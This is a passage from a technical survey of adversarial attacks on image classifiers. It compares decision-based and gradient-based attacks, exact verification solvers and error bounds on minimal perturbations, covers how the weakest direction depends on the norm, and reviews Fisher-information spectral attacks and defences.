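The straight line from the original image to an image of the target class always reaches that class, and attacks such as HopSkipJump can start from that image. Sign-vector attacks have to round the direction to +1s and −1s, and the rounded direction often misses the class. Yuan and colleagues found that it reached the target class for 39% of image pairs on CIFAR-10 and 10% on ImageNet. When they used an image from some other class, the figures fell to 21% and 0.5%.

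GuidedRay generates more candidates by adding noise to the target-class image, rotating it, cropping it or changing its colours. It replaces each component of the resulting directions with its sign, then tests one point along each direction with a single query. If that point has the target label, GuidedRay passes the direction to RayS's search. The test can reject a usable direction, because the ray might reach the target class at another distance.

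Variety among the candidates matters more than their individual quality, because similar directions tend to fail together. On CIFAR-10, Yuan and colleagues compared sets of 200 candidates that differed little from the original direction with sets that differed a lot. The share of individual directions that worked barely changed, from 38% to 40%, but the share of sets with at least one working direction rose from 73% to 98%.

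The next table reports the two stages separately, giving the percentage of images for which each attack found any working direction within 10,000 queries and the percentage for which it found a small enough perturbation within 5,000. The ℓ∞ limit on the perturbation was 0.03 for the CIFAR datasets and 0.2 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Direction found: RayS | Direction found: GuidedRay | Attack succeeded: RayS | Attack succeeded: GuidedRay |
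|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 41.6 | 90.6 | 38.9 | 81.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.5 | 41.2 | 3.0 | 30.4 |
| ImageNet | 0.0 | 42.0 | 0.0 | 40.2 |

On ImageNet, GuidedRay's two figures are almost equal, so most of its failures probably occurred because it never found a direction. Starting from one target-class image, it beat the best competing attack by about 12 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 4 to 5 on the other datasets. With 30 target-class images, its success rate on ImageNet rose from 40% to 77%. Many images that had seemed robust when the attack used one starting image were therefore vulnerable along directions it hadn't tried.

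A working direction is much easier to find in untargeted attacks, where any wrong label counts as success. On ImageNet, GuidedRay and RayS had nearly equal success rates of 93.9% and 93.4% after 5,000 queries at a perturbation limit of 0.03. HopSkipJump reached only 19.2% under the same conditions, so restricting the search to sign vectors helped far more than a better starting point.

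## How far the best attacks are from the true minimum

Attacks give only upper bounds on the distance to the decision boundary, so even the best perturbations in AttackBench may be longer than necessary. For small networks, exact solvers can find the true distance because they prove that no smaller perturbation exists.

### How exact solvers work

If we fix which ReLUs in a network are on (passing their input through) and which are off (outputting zero), the logits become linear functions of the image, and the smallest change that flips the label is easy to find. An exact solver therefore has to search over the on/off patterns.

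Suppose the input is a single number x, the score gap is f(x) = 4 + x − 6·ReLU(x − 1), and the search starts at 0. With the ReLU off (x ≤ 1), the gap is 4 + x, which reaches zero at −4. With it on (x ≥ 1), the gap is 10 − 5x, which reaches zero at 2. The distance from the start to the nearest boundary point is therefore 2. DeepFool uses only the slope at 0, so it goes to −4, twice as far as necessary and in the opposite direction.

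Many solvers represent each ReLU's state by a variable a, which is 1 for on and 0 for off. If the ReLU's input z lies between −L and U, four constraints fix its output y:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ U·a,  y ≤ z + L·(1 − a)

The constraints force y = z when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. Further constraints limit the size of the change to the input and require the classifier to give it a wrong label. The solver tries both values of a for one ReLU after another and drops a branch once it proves that the branch contains no solution.

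Some solvers, such as MIPVerify, minimise the distance directly. Others only determine whether an adversarial example exists within a given radius, and a binary search then narrows down the distance. If the solver finds an example, the distance to it becomes the new upper bound; if it proves there is none, the radius becomes the new lower bound. In the example above, the answers for radii of 3, 1.5 and 2.25 are yes, no and yes, so the distance lies between 1.5 and 2.25. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) speeds up this search by skipping combinations of ReLU states already ruled out at a larger radius, since they can't produce a wrong label within a smaller one either.

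### Why exact solvers don't scale

A network with 50 ReLUs has about a quadrillion on-off patterns, and each extra ReLU doubles the number. Solvers rule out most of them in large groups, but the worst-case running time of every known method still grows exponentially.

In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within a given radius is NP-complete. They built a network that computes a logical formula, so that finding an adversarial example means finding values that make the formula true. A fast method that worked for every ReLU network would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

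Under a standard assumption about randomised algorithms, no exact method is fast on average for every starting network, even with small random errors in every weight. Soltanalian (2026) proved this in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, so the difficulty doesn't depend on precisely chosen weights. Both results concern the worst case, and typical trained networks may be easier.

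Verification is hardest at radii close to the true minimum distance. The experiments in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) allowed an hour per query, and many timeouts occurred where the answer changes from "no adversarial example" to "one exists". At much smaller radii, rough bounds are enough to rule out a wrong label, and at much larger ones, adversarial examples are easier to find. Resolving the last few per cent of the distance can therefore take far longer than estimating it roughly.

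### Attacks compared with exact answers

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, checked the Carlini-Wagner attack with an exact solver called Reluplex. They used a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden neurons and a second version of it with adversarial training. For each of ten images and each of the nine wrong labels, they started from the Carlini-Wagner perturbation and narrowed the range until the upper and lower bounds were within 0.001 of each other. The table covers the cases that the solver finished:

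| Network and norm | Finished, out of 90 | Carlini-Wagner, average size | Exact, average size | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, ℓ∞ | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Normal, ℓ1 | 6 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Carlini and colleagues set aside the second row because it has only six cases. In the other rows, the attack's perturbations were on average about 6.6% to 13% longer than the exact ones. But in many cases the exact perturbation was 30% or 40% shorter than the attack's.

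On the normal network in ℓ∞, Carlini-Wagner's average perturbation was 0.042 for the 38 cases the solver finished but 0.063 for all 90, so the solver mostly finished cases where the boundary was near. The attack's error on the unfinished cases is unknown.

The exact distances also confirm that adversarial training helped this network. In the 35 cases that the solver finished on both versions of the network, adversarial training raised the average ℓ∞ distance from 0.039 to 0.165. The attack's relative error was about the same on both versions, so the attack had measured the improvement correctly. In seven of the 35 cases, however, adversarial training brought the boundary closer.

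Marro and Lombardi ran a much larger comparison, on about 2,300 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset they trained nine small networks, with roughly 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, using ordinary training and two kinds of adversarial training. For each image they kept the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation found by any of seven methods, including DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and the Brendel-Bethge attack. They then computed the exact minimum with MIPVerify. The experiment took about 45,000 core-hours.

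| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average excess over the exact distance | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| Images with an excess below 1/255 | 79.8% | 98.4% |
| R² between attack and exact distances | 0.992 | 0.997 |

The percentage excess is the most informative of these figures, because an excess of just under 1/255 may be a large part of a short distance. If the boundary is 2/255 away, a perturbation that is 40% too long still passes the test.

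R² measures how well a straight line fitted to the attack's distance predicts the exact distance, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Marro and Lombardi suggest using such a line to correct the attacks' overestimates. Running the same attacks with much less computation took about eight hours on a desktop computer and gave almost the same accuracy.

They left out the images for which MIPVerify couldn't prove that it had found the minimum, on average 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10. If the attacks also do worse on these images, the true average error is larger than reported. The networks were also weak by current standards. Even with ordinary training, the CIFAR-10 networks classified only about half of the images correctly.

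Marro and Lombardi published the exact and approximate adversarial examples as a dataset called UG100. Anyone with a new attack can run it on the same networks and compare its perturbations with the exact ones, without repeating the slow computation.

### Error bounds close to the boundary

For images near the boundary, one can limit the error without an exact solver. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, studied a very simple attack that follows the gradient at the input in a straight line until the label changes. Let d be the true ℓ2 boundary distance and t the distance along this line. For any chosen angle α between 0 and 45 degrees, they proved that every image close enough to a smooth boundary satisfies

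d ≤ t ≤ 2 cos α · d

The proof uses two facts about images near the boundary. First, the gradient at the image is within an angle α of the normal at the nearest boundary point. Second, the boundary around that point is nearly flat, so the walk crosses it before advancing (1 + β)d along the normal, where β is a small allowance for bending. At an angle of α, advancing that far takes a walk of length (1 + β)d/cos α, which equals 2 cos α · d when β = cos 2α.

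Brau and colleagues single out the factor 2 cos α = 1.46, for which their formulas guarantee the widest region. If the line meets the boundary at t = 0.1, an image in that region has no adversarial example closer than 0.1/1.46 = 0.068.

It is hard to know whether an image is in the region, because the region's width depends on how small the gradient gets and how fast it changes near the boundary, which nobody can calculate for a typical network. Brau and colleagues estimated the width from test images and got 0.59 for an MNIST network and 0.13 for a CIFAR-10 network. These regions contained 970 and 852 test images. For about two of the MNIST images and one of the CIFAR-10 images, the lower bound was larger than a perturbation that an attack had already found. The theorem is sound, but when the width is estimated, the lower bound is usually correct rather than guaranteed.

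### Lower bounds for larger networks

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) used exact solvers to find upper and lower bounds on ℓ∞ boundary distances for twelve MNIST networks. They reached their intended precision of 0.002 for all but 61 of 2,301 combinations of image and network, using an average of about three and a half CPU-hours per training image. For convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs, they found that exact verification required too much computation to give dependable results.

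Solvers can now answer some questions about much larger networks. The main track of the field's 2025 annual competition included image classifiers with up to 3.8 million parameters (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A second track included VGG-16, which has 138 million, though some of its tests allowed changes to only a single pixel. The vision transformers had only two or three layers, and their tests allowed ℓ∞ changes of only 1/255. Each test covers a fixed set of changes. Proving that none of them flips the label gives a lower bound on the distance to the boundary, but that bound may be far below the true distance.

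An ℓ0 lower bound is a number of pixels that an attacker can change without affecting the label. *FocusBranch* (2026) reports proofs for 2,799 of 3,189 cases with limits of three to six pixels. The proofs succeeded in 99.8% of cases at three pixels and 86.6% at five, so they become harder as the lower bound approaches the true distance.

Incomplete verifiers save time by replacing the exact problem with an easier one that includes behavior the network can't produce. *Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026) explains that a proof for the easier problem also holds for the original, but a failed proof doesn't mean that an adversarial example exists.

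A network's Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast its logits can change, gives a lower bound that takes even less computation. In ℓ2, if the winning logit leads by m, no change to the input smaller than m/(√2·L) can flip the label. For ordinary networks, easily computed estimates of L are usually far too large, so the bound is tiny. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews networks built to keep L at 1, which give useful bounds from a single forward pass.

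In a signed distance classifier, the score gap equals the distance to the boundary. The bound is therefore exact, and the gradient lies along the shortest path to the boundary, so finding the size and direction of the smallest perturbation requires no search. Ordinary networks don't have this property, so an attack on them still needs a separate check of how close it comes to the minimum.

*E-Globe* (2026) suggests that some common attacks are much less accurate on the related problem of finding how small the winning class's lead can become within a fixed ℓ∞ radius. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, E-Globe's estimates were within 0.005 of the optimum, while those from PGD, a standard fixed-budget attack that repeats small gradient steps, were often more than 0.2 above it. These are errors in the score gap, so they aren't directly comparable with the percentages for distance.

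### From length to direction

The cosine rule for flat boundaries gives a perturbation's error in direction from its excess length. A perturbation that ends on the boundary and is k times as long as the shortest one makes an angle of arccos(1/k) with it.

That rule applies to ℓ2, but the exact comparisons mainly used ℓ∞. Suppose an attack moves every pixel value by the same amount, as the ℓ∞ minimum for a flat boundary does, but moves some of them in the wrong direction. If those values carry a share s of the total gradient weight, the attack closes the gap at only 1 − 2s times the best possible rate, so k = 1/(1 − 2s).

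| Excess length | Angle from the shortest path, ℓ2 | Share of gradient weight with the wrong sign, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11° | 1.0% |
| 4% | 16° | 1.9% |
| 7% | 21° | 3.3% |
| 13% | 28° | 5.8% |
| 43% | 46° | 15% |

The last row matches the cases in which Carlini and colleagues found an exact perturbation 30% shorter than the attack's. The share of pixels with the wrong sign can be much larger than the share of weight those pixels carry. If half of the pixels carried only 5.8% of the weight, an attack could give all of them the wrong sign and its perturbation would be only 13% too long.

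For a flat boundary, the errors in the table are the largest consistent with the perturbation's length. If the perturbation is too long partly because it overshoots the boundary, the error in its direction is smaller. Even the "exact" examples could have some error in direction, because Carlini and colleagues' tolerance of 0.001 is nearly 3% of their average ℓ∞ distance of 0.038 on the normal network. That allows an error between those in the first two rows.

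If several boundaries lie at similar distances, a perturbation can be close to the minimum length and still point in a very different direction from the true minimum. Suppose one class begins 1 unit to the right of an image and another begins 1.02 units to the left. An attack that finds the second boundary returns a perturbation that is only 2% too long but points in the opposite direction.

Carlini and colleagues saw signs of this problem in the cases with the largest errors. Gradient descent first moved away from the exact solution, then settled in a worse local minimum. When they started it with a small step toward the exact solution, it converged to that solution. Random starting steps didn't help much, so the usual remedy, restarting from random points, may fail in these cases.

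The proven error bound near the boundary also constrains direction only weakly. The factor of 1.46 corresponds to α = 43 degrees, so the gradient can point up to 43 degrees away from the shortest path and still satisfy the theorem's conditions.

Marro and Lombardi compare distances. They point out that checking robustness requires only a predictable estimate of the distance, so the attack need not find the closest adversarial example. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it means a high R² is not evidence that the attacks found the weakest direction. UG100 contains the adversarial examples, so one could use it to calculate the angle between each attack's perturbation and the exact one.

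### When gradients fail

The small errors in these comparisons were measured on networks whose gradients were useful to the attacks. Under gradient masking, a gradient-based attack may find a much longer perturbation than necessary, or none at all.

One cause is that the cross-entropy loss saturates, so it barely changes once the network is very confident. With two classes and a logit gap of f, the slope of the loss with respect to the gap has size 1/(1 + eᶠ). This is about 0.00005 for a gap of 10 and 0.000000002 for a gap of 20. At a gap a little above 100, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. The fast gradient sign method can still work with a tiny gradient because it uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, but if the gradient is exactly zero, it has no direction in which to move the input.

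Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, used the fast gradient sign method to estimate how much boundary lies in different parts of the input space. In networks trained well past the point of best test performance, inputs away from the boundary increasingly had vanishingly small loss gradients, many of them computed as exactly zero. This made the attack much less effective at points that weren't reasonably close to the training data. They recommend a different attack for those regions. Otherwise, a failed search could make a region look far from any boundary simply because the network is very confident there.

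Attacks that use the logit gap avoid this kind of saturation, but the logits can also be flat. Changing the earlier example to f(x) = 4 − 5·ReLU(x − 1) makes the slope at x = 0 exactly zero. DeepFool then has no direction to follow, although the boundary is only 1.8 away. An exact solver still finds the boundary because it checks the case where the ReLU is on.

Gradient-based attacks can also go wrong when gradients change abruptly over short distances, as on the AttackBench network where DeepFool and FAB did badly. Exact solvers are too slow for most networks of that size, but a label-only attack offers a partial check. If it finds a smaller perturbation, the gradient-based attacks overestimated the minimum distance, and masked gradients are one likely reason. If it doesn't, the gradients may still be masking a closer boundary that the label-only attack also missed.

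## How the answer changes with the measure of size and of damage

An exact solver finds the smallest perturbation only in the norm its user chooses. In another norm, the same network can have a different weakest direction at the same image. The weakest direction can also depend on the definition of damage. So far damage has meant a changed label, but several researchers define the weakest direction as the one in which the output probabilities change fastest.

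### Why each norm has its own direction

The best step towards a flat boundary depends on the norm, as DeepFool's versions for other norms show. If the score gap has gradient w, the weakest direction is that of the size-1 change r that maximizes w·r. This maximum is called the dual norm of w.

- In ℓ2, w·r is the length of w times the cosine of the angle between w and r. The maximum is therefore ‖w‖, with r pointing along w.
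- In ℓ∞, no coordinate of r can exceed 1 in absolute value, so w·r is at most |w₁| + |w₂| + … To reach this, every coordinate must have size 1 and the same sign as its weight.
- In ℓ1, the absolute values of r's coordinates add up to 1, so w·r is at most a weighted average of the |wⱼ|, which can't exceed the largest of them. To reach that limit, the whole change must go into the coordinate with the largest weight.

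For w = (3, 4), the dual norm is 5 when the perturbation is measured in ℓ2, 7 when it is measured in ℓ∞, and 4 when it is measured in ℓ1. Dividing the gap of 10 by each dual norm gives the three distances in the earlier linear example. The next table gives the size of each solution in all three norms. The nonzero entries of the solutions are negative because the gap has to fall.

| Change that reaches the boundary | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 |
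|---|---|---|---|
| (−1.2, −1.6), against the gradient | 2.00 | 1.60 | 2.80 |
| (−1.43, −1.43), equal in both coordinates | 2.02 | 1.43 | 2.86 |
| (0, −2.5), second coordinate only | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

Each direction is the weakest in one norm but not in the other two. The differences are modest with two coordinates, but they grow with the number of inputs. If the 3,072 weights for a CIFAR-10 image looked like random draws from a normal distribution, the ℓ∞ direction would be about 37 degrees from the ℓ2 direction, and the ℓ1 direction would be about 86 degrees from the ℓ2 direction. We could then learn almost nothing from an ℓ2 attack about where the model is weakest in ℓ1.

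### Robust in one norm, fragile in another

Suppose no ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255 flips the label of a CIFAR-10 image. The changes covered by this guarantee fill a cube whose corners are 1.74 from the centre in ℓ2 distance, but the centres of its faces are only 0.031 away. An ℓ2 attacker can put the whole change into one colour value of one pixel, so the guarantee ensures only that no ℓ2 change of up to 0.031 flips the label. That is about one sixteenth of the 0.5 that researchers often allow in ℓ2 tests.

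Tramèr and Boneh (2019) report in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that defences designed for one type of perturbation sometimes make a model more vulnerable to others. They prove that this trade-off must exist in a simple statistical setting and find similar trade-offs on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Training on several types of attack at once helped less than they had hoped. An MNIST network trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks reached only 50% robust accuracy, partly because the training masked its gradients.

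Provable guarantees don't carry over reliably from one norm to another either. *Provable robustness against all adversarial lₚ-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) describes an MNIST network trained with both a method for provable ℓ1 robustness and adversarial training in ℓ∞. Its error rate under attack was provably at most 15.7% in ℓ1 and 25.4% in ℓ2, but the proofs gave no limit below 100% in ℓ∞. Attacks in ℓ∞ caused errors on only 9.4% of images, so the network may be fairly robust there, though this wasn't proved. A second network, trained with the two norms swapped, had a useful guarantee in ℓ∞ but none in ℓ1 or ℓ2.

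### Measuring damage by the output probabilities

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much a set of probabilities has changed. If pₖ(x) is the probability that a classifier gives to class k, a change r to the input produces a divergence of

KL = Σₖ pₖ(x) · log[pₖ(x) / pₖ(x + r)]

This is zero when the probabilities stay the same. To find which small change makes it largest, let gₖ be the gradient of log pₖ with respect to the input, and define the Fisher information matrix as

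F(x) = Σₖ pₖ gₖgₖᵀ

Statisticians usually take these gradients with respect to a model's parameters, but here the input plays that role. The matrix comes out of the KL divergence in three steps:

1. To second order, log pₖ(x + r) is log pₖ(x) + gₖ·r + ½rᵀHₖr, where Hₖ holds the second derivatives. Substituting this gives KL ≈ −Σₖ pₖgₖ·r − ½rᵀ(Σₖ pₖHₖ)r.
2. The first term is zero. Each pₖgₖ is the gradient of pₖ, and these gradients cancel because the probabilities always add up to 1.
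3. Each Hₖ equals ∇²pₖ/pₖ − gₖgₖᵀ. After weighting by pₖ and adding, the ∇²pₖ terms cancel for the same reason, which leaves −F.

For a small change r, KL ≈ ½rᵀFr. An eigenvector of F is a direction that F stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue λ is the stretching factor. Among changes of Euclidean length ε, one along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue (the leading eigenvector) produces the greatest divergence, about ½ε²λ.

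Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, show that F is also the variance of the logits' gradients, with each class weighted by its probability. A variance can be written as a sum over pairs, so

F = Σ pᵢpⱼ wᵢⱼwᵢⱼᵀ, summed over all pairs of classes i and j,

where wᵢⱼ is the difference between the gradients of logits i and j. DeepFool picks one of these differences at each step, whereas the Fisher matrix blends them all, and a pair counts for little if either class is improbable.

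### The spectral attack

Kenway (2018), in *Vulnerability of Deep Learning*, used an analogy with statistical physics to argue that small changes along the leading eigenvector are likely to cause errors, but did not test the idea on a network. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, turned it into the one-step spectral attack. The attack starts from a random direction v and repeatedly replaces v with Fv, rescaled to length 1, until v converges to the leading eigenvector. The product Fv is Σₖ pₖ(gₖ·v)gₖ, so the attack never has to store F, which would have more than nine million entries for a CIFAR-10 image. The attack then moves the input along the eigenvector, in whichever of the two directions raises the loss.

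For ImageNet, Zhao and colleagues also sampled classes according to their probabilities instead of using all 1,000. That cut the time for one calculation from 48 seconds to about 3.

They criticise earlier attacks for treating the input space as flat. They argue that when the output is a probability distribution, straight-line distance is a poor measure of how much it has changed. Raising a probability from 0.001 to 0.01 covers the same straight-line distance as raising it from 0.5 to 0.509, but the first change makes the class ten times as likely. They therefore measure the distance between two inputs by how much the output differs between them, which makes the input space curved.

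The criticism applies more to how damage is measured than to how size is measured. The spectral attack still has to limit the Euclidean length of the change, because in a two-class model the Fisher length of a path depends only on how the probability changes along it. Every path on which the probability falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.5 has the same Fisher length, so by Fisher length alone no direction would be weaker than another.

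### With two classes, the two measures agree

Let p be the probability of the winning class, and let w be the gradient of the gap between the two logits. There is only one pair of classes, so F = p(1 − p)wwᵀ. For any direction v of length 1,

vᵀFv = p(1 − p)(w·v)²

This is largest when v is parallel to w, so w is the leading eigenvector whenever it is nonzero. DeepFool's first step lies along the same line, in the direction that lowers the winning class's probability.

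The leading eigenvector matches only the first step of DeepFool, and both may not point toward the nearest part of the boundary. In the parabola example, starting from (0, 0.1), both point 45 degrees away from the shortest path.

The gradient of the loss also lies along w when there are two classes, so the spectral attack can beat a gradient step only if other classes matter. This may be why its advantage was small in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. They searched for the smallest change that fooled a network under each attack and reported the average ℓ2 size, with the success rate in brackets:

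| Network | Gradient step | Spectral attack |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 2.11 (95.0%) | 1.80 (95.7%) |
| Shallow VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.11 (95.2%) | 1.06 (97.9%) |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.48 (100%) | 0.47 (100%) |

The perturbations were 15% shorter on MNIST but only 2% shorter on ImageNet. The comparison didn't include DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner, which search for the nearest boundary, so it provides no evidence that following the leading eigenvector is a better way to find that boundary.

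Zhao and colleagues also found that the size of the perturbation needed to fool the network fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue. This is expected for confident predictions. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* shows that if a single rival class trails by a gap g, the largest eigenvalue is about e^(−g)‖w‖². Its logarithm is −g plus a term that depends on the length of the gradient w. Among images with similar gradients, a larger gap therefore means a smaller eigenvalue and a more distant boundary, so the eigenvalue can indicate which images are fragile even if the eigenvector points to the wrong class.

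### With three classes, they can part

Suppose a classifier with linear logits assigns the origin to class A. At the origin, B's logit is 1 below A's, and C's is 6 below. The gradient of B's logit minus A's is (1, 0), and the gradient of C's logit minus A's is (0, 8). B's boundary is 1/1 = 1 away and C's is 6/8 = 0.75 away, so the minimal perturbation is (0, 0.75).

The probabilities are proportional to 1, e⁻¹ and e⁻⁶, which gives 0.730 for A, 0.268 for B and 0.0018 for C. Taking A's gradient as zero, the entries of the Fisher matrix are

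- F₁₁ = 0.268 × (1 − 0.268) × 1² = 0.196
- F₂₂ = 0.0018 × (1 − 0.0018) × 8² = 0.116
- F₁₂ = −0.268 × 0.0018 × 1 × 8 = −0.004

The largest eigenvalue is 0.197, and its eigenvector is (0.999, −0.048), less than 3 degrees from B's axis. C's logit changes eight times as fast as B's, which becomes a factor of 64 in the matrix, but C is so improbable that B still contributes more to it. The label changes at a distance of 1.00 along this eigenvector, a third farther than the minimal perturbation.

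Even as a measure of the change in probabilities, the eigenvector is reliable only for small steps. The next table gives the exact KL divergence after steps of different lengths:

| Step length | Towards B | Towards C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0010 | 0.0008 |
| 0.20 | 0.0040 | 0.0042 |
| 0.50 | 0.026 | 0.085 |
| 0.75 | 0.061 | 0.536 |

Moving towards C changes the probabilities more beyond a length of about 0.19, a quarter of the way to the nearest boundary, and nearly nine times as much at 0.75. Much of the disagreement here arises because the Fisher matrix describes the classifier only very near the input. A researcher who measured the KL divergence over the whole distance would choose C, as DeepFool does.

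### The case for each measure

The Fisher measure covers all the classes and needs no search for a boundary. For ten classes, the leading eigenvector comes from a 10 × 10 matrix, however large the image is. The measure also includes damage that leaves the label unchanged. If a hospital ranks patients by predicted risk, lowering a patient's probability from 0.9 to 0.6 can do harm even though the predicted class is the same.

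However, the direction depends on how confident the network is. Dividing all the logits by 2 changes no labels or boundaries, but in the three-class example it raises C's probability from 0.0018 to 0.030 and rotates the leading eigenvector to within about 3 degrees of C's axis. Two networks that make identical decisions can therefore have very different "most sensitive" directions, even though DeepFool takes the same steps on both.

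Boundary distance measures how far an input must move to change the decision, so it is the relevant measure if a system acts only on the label. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, give a theoretical reason to focus on it. They compare a classifier's error rate under attack with the lowest error rate possible without attacks. The difference comes from the classifier's excess error without attacks and the probability that an input lies within the attack's reach of a different label. They prove that the difference is always between half the sum of these two quantities and the whole sum. How sharply the probabilities change before the boundary has no separate effect.

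Boundary distance doesn't measure how wrong the network is past the boundary, so two boundaries at the same distance count equally even if the network is barely wrong beyond one and confidently wrong beyond the other. Boundary distance is also much harder to compute exactly than an eigenvector.

Zhang, Peng and Yang's paper also contains a result about direction, but it concerns the data rather than a trained network. They let the true probability of a class vary more smoothly along some input coordinates than along others. In the worst case, the unavoidable damage from an attack depends on the least smooth coordinate, and extra smoothness in the others doesn't reduce its order of magnitude. In one of their cases, the damage is proportional to the attack's radius to the power 0.75, so an attack with a tenth of the radius still does more than a sixth of the damage.

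### Following a curved path

If the input space is curved, the most damaging path may also be curved. Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel (2022), in *Canonical foliations of neural networks*, approximate such a path with two straight steps. Their attack moves part of a fixed Euclidean distance along the leading eigenvector of the Fisher matrix, recomputes the matrix at the new point, and moves the remaining distance along the new leading eigenvector. They describe their aim as the reverse of a smallest-perturbation attack, because they fix the size of the change and accept that it may not flip the label.

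The two-step attack was first tested on a small network that had learned the XOR function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It fooled the network slightly more often than the one-step attack, by about half a percentage point over the whole input square and almost one point near the centre, where the curvature is greatest. It also did better on MNIST, where its advantage was small for small budgets, because a straight line is accurate enough there, and largest for medium ones. For very large budgets, the two-step approximation became inaccurate too.

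This gain may depend little on Fisher geometry. The XOR network has only two classes, so its leading eigenvector is the gradient of the score gap, and the experiment compares two gradient steps with one. DeepFool and other iterative attacks also recompute gradients along the way, so their paths bend too. Tron and colleagues compared their attack only with the one-step version, which can't separate the benefit of the geometry from that of recomputing the gradient.

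When an attack follows a bent path, its first step may point in a different direction from the final perturbation. The size of that perturbation depends only on where the path ends, so the relevant direction runs straight from the original image to the endpoint. The same is true of the semicircular search in *CGBA*, which does not use Fisher distances.

### Eigenvalues as a target for defences

If a large eigenvalue means a classifier is fragile, a defence could try to reduce it. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue of Fisher Information Matrix*, wanted to penalise the largest eigenvalue during training but found it too hard to compute. They instead penalised the sum of the eigenvalues, which is at least as large, and measured sensitivity to changes in the output probabilities rather than in the input. The penalty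 then becomes Σ 1/pₖ, which discourages confident predictions.

Networks trained this way were reportedly harder to fool, but the derivation has a gap. With two classes, the penalty equals 1/(p(1 − p)) and is smallest at p = 0.5. The eigenvalue for the input is p(1 − p)‖w‖², which is largest at p = 0.5 for a fixed gradient w. The penalty can therefore lower this eigenvalue only if training also shortens the gradient. Any benefit may come from such side effects.

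*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026), a paper about poisoned training data, penalises the length of the input gradient. According to the paper, this limits the total sensitivity over all directions rather than the sensitivity in the worst direction. The paper's "input Fisher" matrix is also a different object, because it averages the gradients of the training loss over many inputs.

In *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train networks on images altered along the leading eigenvector. They object to ordinary adversarial training because it can produce "pseudo-attacks", which raise the loss without changing the label. Their own direction has the same problem in the three-class example, where a step of 0.75 along it raises the loss but leaves the label at A. A step of the same length towards C reaches the boundary.

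They also use only the signs of the eigenvector's entries, changing every pixel by the same amount, although their theorem is about the ℓ2 norm. In the three-class example, taking the signs would turn (0.999, −0.048) into (1, −1), so a tiny component pointing away from the nearest class would become half of the change.

The method still worked well on CIFAR-10. The next table compares four ways of training a ResNet-18. TRADES penalises the KL divergence between the outputs for original and altered images. The hybrid method, also from Wei and colleagues, trains on images that maximise the usual loss plus that divergence. The last two columns give accuracy under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 and under a ten-step Carlini-Wagner attack.

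| Training | Median largest eigenvalue | AutoAttack | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.144 | 62.4% | 46.2% |
| TRADES | 0.301 | 64.9% | 48.7% |
| Hybrid | 0.113 | 70.2% | 60.3% |
| Leading eigenvector | 0.029 | 70.5% | 55.3% |

Training along the leading eigenvector reduced the largest eigenvalue, but the eigenvalue predicts robustness poorly here. TRADES has twice PGD's eigenvalue but is more robust. The hybrid network has four times the eigenvalue of the last one, but is equally robust under AutoAttack and more robust under Carlini-Wagner.

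On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the hybrid method was slightly better under AutoAttack on all three networks tested. Wei and colleagues suggest three reasons. The two more plausible ones are that the networks had not learned the task well and that a single step is less reliable than several. The third, that so many classes make the estimate of the Fisher matrix noisy, seems unlikely because their algorithm calculates the matrix from all the classes without sampling. All the methods did worse on a vision transformer, whose input gradients varied more from batch to batch.

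Using the eigenvalue as a robustness score has similar difficulties. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* proposes two such scores, the average of the largest eigenvalue over a set of images and the average of its reciprocal. On CIFAR-10, the two scores rank two of the four networks tested in opposite orders. A vision transformer is more robust than ResNet-18 by the average eigenvalue (0.61 against 0.77, where lower is better), but ResNet-18 is more robust by the average reciprocal (125 against 77, where higher is better) and under both attacks in the experiment. A few very sensitive images can dominate the average eigenvalue, and a few images on which the network is extremely confident can dominate the average reciprocal.

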